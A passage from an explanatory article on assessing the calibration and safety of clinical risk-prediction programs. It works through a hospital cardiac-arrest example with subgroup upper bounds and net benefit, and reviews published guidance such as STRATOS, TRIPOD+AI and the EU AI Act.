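4. *Calibration and event counts for subgroups named before the test.* These catch errors that cancel out across the whole sample.
5. *Results at the decision thresholds in use.* These catch a program that does well only at thresholds nobody uses.
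6. *Results on data from changed conditions.* These catch calibration that holds only where the developers collected their data.
7. *A list of the risks that the sample is too small to check.* This stops readers from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

The assessor should set an acceptance limit for each step before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily find a reason to accept a disappointing figure.

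### A program that passes on its average score

Suppose a hospital wants to use a program that predicts patients' risk of cardiac arrest to make two decisions. Nurses would check patients every hour if their predicted risk is above 5%, and would stop overnight checks if it is below 0.5%. The hospital tests the program on 20,000 patients.

| Stated risk | Patients | Predicted arrests | Actual arrests | Actual rate |
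|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 20 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 6,000 | 120 | 120 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 300 | 290 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 470 | 47.0% |
| All | 20,000 | 940 | 940 | 4.7% |

The program's Brier score is 0.0345, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0325 to 0.0364. Predicting the base rate for every patient would score 0.0448, so the program's skill score is 23%. A sensible limit for this step is the performance of whatever the program would replace. If the hospital's paper chart has a skill score of 15% on the same patients, the program passes easily, since even the lower confidence bound on its skill score is 21%.

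The components of the score look good too. Uncertainty is 0.0448, resolution is 0.0104 and miscalibration is only 0.00005. Relabelling the forecasts can easily remove miscalibration, so the hospital might require that it offset no more than 5% of the resolution. Here it offsets 0.5%, and chance alone would produce about a third of that in a perfectly calibrated program. Most of the miscalibration comes from the 50% forecasts, which were three percentage points too high. The 0.2% forecasts, which understated the risk threefold, contribute only about a seventh.

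### Checking small risks

An ordinary reliability diagram would also hide this understatement. On a diagram 10 centimetres wide, 0.2% and 0.6% are less than half a millimetre apart. A logarithmic scale solves this by making that gap as wide as the gap between 10% and 30%. The assessor should also print the number of patients and events at each point.

The limit on acceptable risk should come from the decision the predictions will be used for. The hospital wants to stop overnight checks only for patients whose risk is below 0.5%, so the assessment has to show that the risk in the program's lowest group is below 0.5%. The observed rate in that group is 0.6%, which is already too high.

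Even an observed rate below 0.5% would not be enough, because it could be due to luck. A better test requires the upper confidence bound to be below 0.5%. This bound is the highest true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For 60 arrests among 10,000 patients, the bound is 0.74%. With 45 arrests, the observed rate would be 0.45%, but the bound would be 0.58%. The program passes only if there are at most 38 arrests in this group. It would pass less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%, and almost always if the true rate were the stated 0.2%.

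Reporting the upper bound also keeps a model from looking safer just because it was tested on few cases. If none of 300 patients has an arrest, the point estimate is zero, but the upper bound is about 1%, because with no events among n cases the bound is roughly 3/n. With a significance test for miscalibration, a model can still look better because the sample is small. Van Calster and colleagues warn that people wrongly take a non-significant result in a small sample as proof of good calibration.

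Before blaming the program, the hospital should read the case notes of the 60 patients. If staff had wrongly recorded an arrest for 0.4% of the patients in this group, those errors would account for the 40 unexpected arrests.

### Subgroups and false alarms

Suppose the hospital named ten groups in advance, and its doctors decided that arrests in any group should not exceed 1.5 times the predicted number. As before, the program passes for a group only if the upper bound on the ratio of actual to predicted arrests is within that limit. It passes for patients over eighty, who had 221 arrests against 210 predicted, with an upper bound of 1.18. It fails for dialysis patients, who had 54 arrests against 30 predicted, with an upper bound of 2.26.

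The program gave 300 dialysis patients a risk of 2%, but 24 of them, or 8%, had an arrest. With a 5% threshold for hourly checks, these patients would have missed checks they should have had. The errors for dialysis patients don't show in the table above because the other patients with the same forecasts had slightly fewer arrests than predicted. Correcting the forecasts for dialysis patients would improve the Brier score by only 0.00006.

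Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the hospital tests ten groups and raises an alarm whenever one has significantly more arrests than predicted, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the groups are independent, a perfectly calibrated program has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty groups, the chance is 64%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of groups, giving each of the ten tests a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The dialysis result would still trigger an alarm, because 54 or more arrests would occur only about once in 20,000 tests if 30 were the right prediction. But the correction makes real errors harder to detect. For a group with 30 predicted arrests and a true risk 1.5 times the stated one, it cuts the chance of an alarm from 79% to 46%. A false alarm usually leads only to a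 second look, so a safety assessor may do better to leave the tests uncorrected and collect fresh data on any group that triggers an alarm.

The upper-bound test needs no correction for testing several groups to keep out unsafe programs. The program must pass in every group, so if arrests in one group really are 1.5 times the prediction or more, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other groups there are. But a good program may fail, because one with a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups has only a 35% chance of passing in all of them.

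Collecting more data is better than loosening the limit. A perfectly calibrated program needs about 44 predicted arrests in a group to have a 90% chance of passing, and about 80 to have a 99% chance. With only the 30 predicted arrests among dialysis patients, a perfectly calibrated program would fail about a quarter of the time, although as many as 54 actual arrests would be extremely unlikely.

### Decisions, new conditions and unchecked risks

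At each decision threshold, the program should do better than both checking everyone and checking nobody. At the 5% threshold, the program has a net benefit of 0.0295, compared with zero for giving nobody hourly checks and −0.0032 for giving them to everyone. At the 0.5% threshold, its net benefit is 0.0417, compared with 0.0422 for keeping overnight checks for everyone, so using the program would make overnight care slightly worse.

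To test the program under changed conditions, the hospital should choose data that resemble the changes it expects, such as patients from another hospital or a later year. Suppose the program predicts 180 arrests at a second hospital and 205 occur. The upper bound on arrests is 1.28 times the prediction, within the limit of 1.5.

This check should include decisions as well as counts. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women recruited after its development. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than it predicted. Using it still gave a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on nobody, at every risk threshold from 5% to 40%. The model needed recalibration, but it was still useful for making decisions.

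The last step covers claims the test could not check. The hospital's sample included only 50 pregnant patients. The program predicted one arrest among them and none occurred, but the upper bound on their arrest rate is about three times the predicted rate. The test also cannot support claims about very small risks. Even with no arrests among the 10,000 lowest-risk patients, the bound would have been 0.03%, so the test could not have shown that a patient's risk was 0.01%. The limit for this step is that no decision to reduce care should depend on a claim the test could not check.

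| Step | Result | Limit set in advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average score | Brier score 0.0345; skill 23%, lower bound 21% | Lower bound above 15% | Pass |
| 2. Parts | Miscalibration cancels 0.5% of resolution | At most 5% | Pass |
| 3. Lowest forecasts | 0.6% have an arrest; upper bound 0.74% | Upper bound below 0.5% | Fail |
| 4. Patients over eighty | 221 arrests, 210 predicted; upper bound 1.18 times prediction | At most 1.5 times | Pass |
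| 4. Dialysis patients | 54 arrests, 30 predicted; upper bound 2.26 times prediction | At most 1.5 times | Fail |
| 4. Pregnant patients | No arrests, 1 predicted; upper bound 3 times prediction | At most 1.5 times | Too few to tell |
| 5. Threshold of 5% | Net benefit 0.0295; best alternative 0 | Better than alternatives | Pass |
| 5. Threshold of 0.5% | Net benefit 0.0417; best alternative 0.0422 | Better than alternatives | Fail |
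| 6. Second hospital | 205 arrests, 180 predicted; upper bound 1.28 times prediction | At most 1.5 times | Pass |
| 7. Unchecked risks | Pregnant patients; risks below 0.03% | No reduction in care depends on them | Keep existing checks |

Despite these results, the hospital could still use the program to decide who gets hourly checks, while giving those checks to all dialysis patients for now and keeping overnight checks for everyone. The developers could change the 0.2% forecasts to 0.6% and correct the forecasts for dialysis patients, but they would need to test these corrections on new patients.

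### Three graphs that show more than the score

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a standard set of three graphs, which they call a *triptych*:

- A *reliability curve* shows calibration. They draw it with CORP, their method for avoiding arbitrary bins.
- A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows how well the forecasts separate events from non-events. It plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the area under it.
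- A *Murphy curve* shows how costly the resulting decisions are. Its height at each threshold is twice the average loss there, so the area under the whole curve is the Brier score.

If one forecaster's Murphy curve is lower than another's at every threshold, that forecaster is better under every proper score and for every user. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the user's threshold.

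Dimitriadis and colleagues compare solar flare forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score (0.184) than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.193). The Korean forecasts were better calibrated, but the Dublin ones were better at separating days with flares from days without. Log loss reversed the ranking because the Korean forecasts had an infinite loss. The Murphy curves show that the Dublin forecasts led to lower losses at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones at thresholds above 50%. A satellite operator who takes precautions at a 10% risk of a flare should therefore choose the Dublin forecasts, despite their worse Brier score.

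The triptych doesn't replace the other checks. Its graphs show all cases together, so opposite errors in different subgroups can still cancel out. On a Murphy curve with a linear scale, the thresholds below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width, so this graph needs an enlarged view of that range too.

### What published guidance asks for

Much of the most detailed guidance comes from medicine, including two papers from STRATOS, an international group that advises on the analysis of observational studies. In one of them, *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. At the first level, the average forecast matches the base rate. At the second, the forecasts are also neither too extreme nor too moderate on average. At the third, each stated probability matches the observed frequency. At the fourth, which they consider unattainable, the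 forecasts are right for every combination of patient characteristics. The hospital program meets the first level exactly, with 940 arrests predicted and 940 observed, which shows how little that level guarantees.

For tests on new populations, the 2019 paper recommends reporting a calibration curve and two summary figures, one for the average error and one for how extreme the forecasts are. It cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. The hospital's test has 940 arrests, well above this minimum, but only 60 of them are in the lowest-risk group and 54 are among dialysis patients. An assessor therefore needs to count events in each group that matters, as well as in the whole sample.

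The paper also shows how miscalibration can matter more than a slightly better ranking. Researchers tested two models of heart-disease risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated the risks. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

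The newer STRATOS review, by Van Calster and colleagues, examines 32 performance measures and warns against using 15 of them. It recommends always reporting the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the event. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same four.

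Van Calster and colleagues do not include the Brier score in their essential set of four. They find it useful for comparing models on the same data, but often less informative than separate checks of calibration and discrimination. They also mention calibration plots for subgroups chosen in advance, but do not count them as essential. These plots should be essential in a safety assessment, because an error in one group can lead to deaths.

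Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals where possible, except for measures of clinical usefulness, where their value is debated. One argument against them is that a hospital choosing between two new options should take the one with the higher expected benefit, however uncertain the difference. But before removing an existing safeguard, it seems reasonable to require evidence that the program justifies the change.

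*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers about medical prediction models. The checklist covers what researchers should report but does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Researchers should justify their sample size, give the number of events in each analysis, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should also describe how the test data differ from the development data and say where readers can find the study protocol. Following the checklist would make the hospital program's failures easier to find, but a study can report everything correctly and the program can still fail badly.

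*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, helps readers judge whether an evaluation is trustworthy. It lists 18 questions about evaluations, including whether the participants were representative, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the researchers assessed performance appropriately, for example through calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

The European Union's AI Act is much less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state this level and the measures used. The article names no measure and sets no minimum. According to the Commission's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Commission's *Article 13* page adds that the instructions must describe foreseeable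 circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups.

This leaves the provider a lot of freedom in choosing a measure. The hospital program's provider could report an accuracy of about 95%, but predicting no arrest for every patient would also be right 95.3% of the time. Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more precise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

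### The case for a single headline score

A single score makes it easy for a buyer to rank five programs, and it gives developers less room than a long report does to choose flattering results. With a dozen measures and ten subgroups, almost any program will look good on something, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the choice of bins alone lets analysts "fudge results".

These are good reasons to report a headline score and to use the same one for every program. But even with a single score, developers can still choose the test patients, the scoring rule and where to clip the forecasts to get a better result. Publishing the whole plan in advance limits this selection more effectively, whether the plan contains one measure or twenty. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this, along with sharing code and data where possible, to prevent what they call performance hacking.

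The forecasts with the best score can also state probabilities that should not be taken literally. In another comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, of 17 sets of forecasts for larger solar flares, the set with clearly the best Brier score gave only probabilities of 0% or 100%. It also led to the lowest losses at most thresholds. But its log loss was infinite, so at least one of its forecasts was wrong, and a user could not tell from the stated probabilities which ones to doubt.

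A buyer can set acceptance limits and still keep most of the convenience of a single score. The buyer first excludes any program that fails a limit for the intended use, then ranks the rest by their average score on the same patients. A developer therefore can't make up for a failure on dialysis patients with a better average. The ranking may contain fewer programs, or none.
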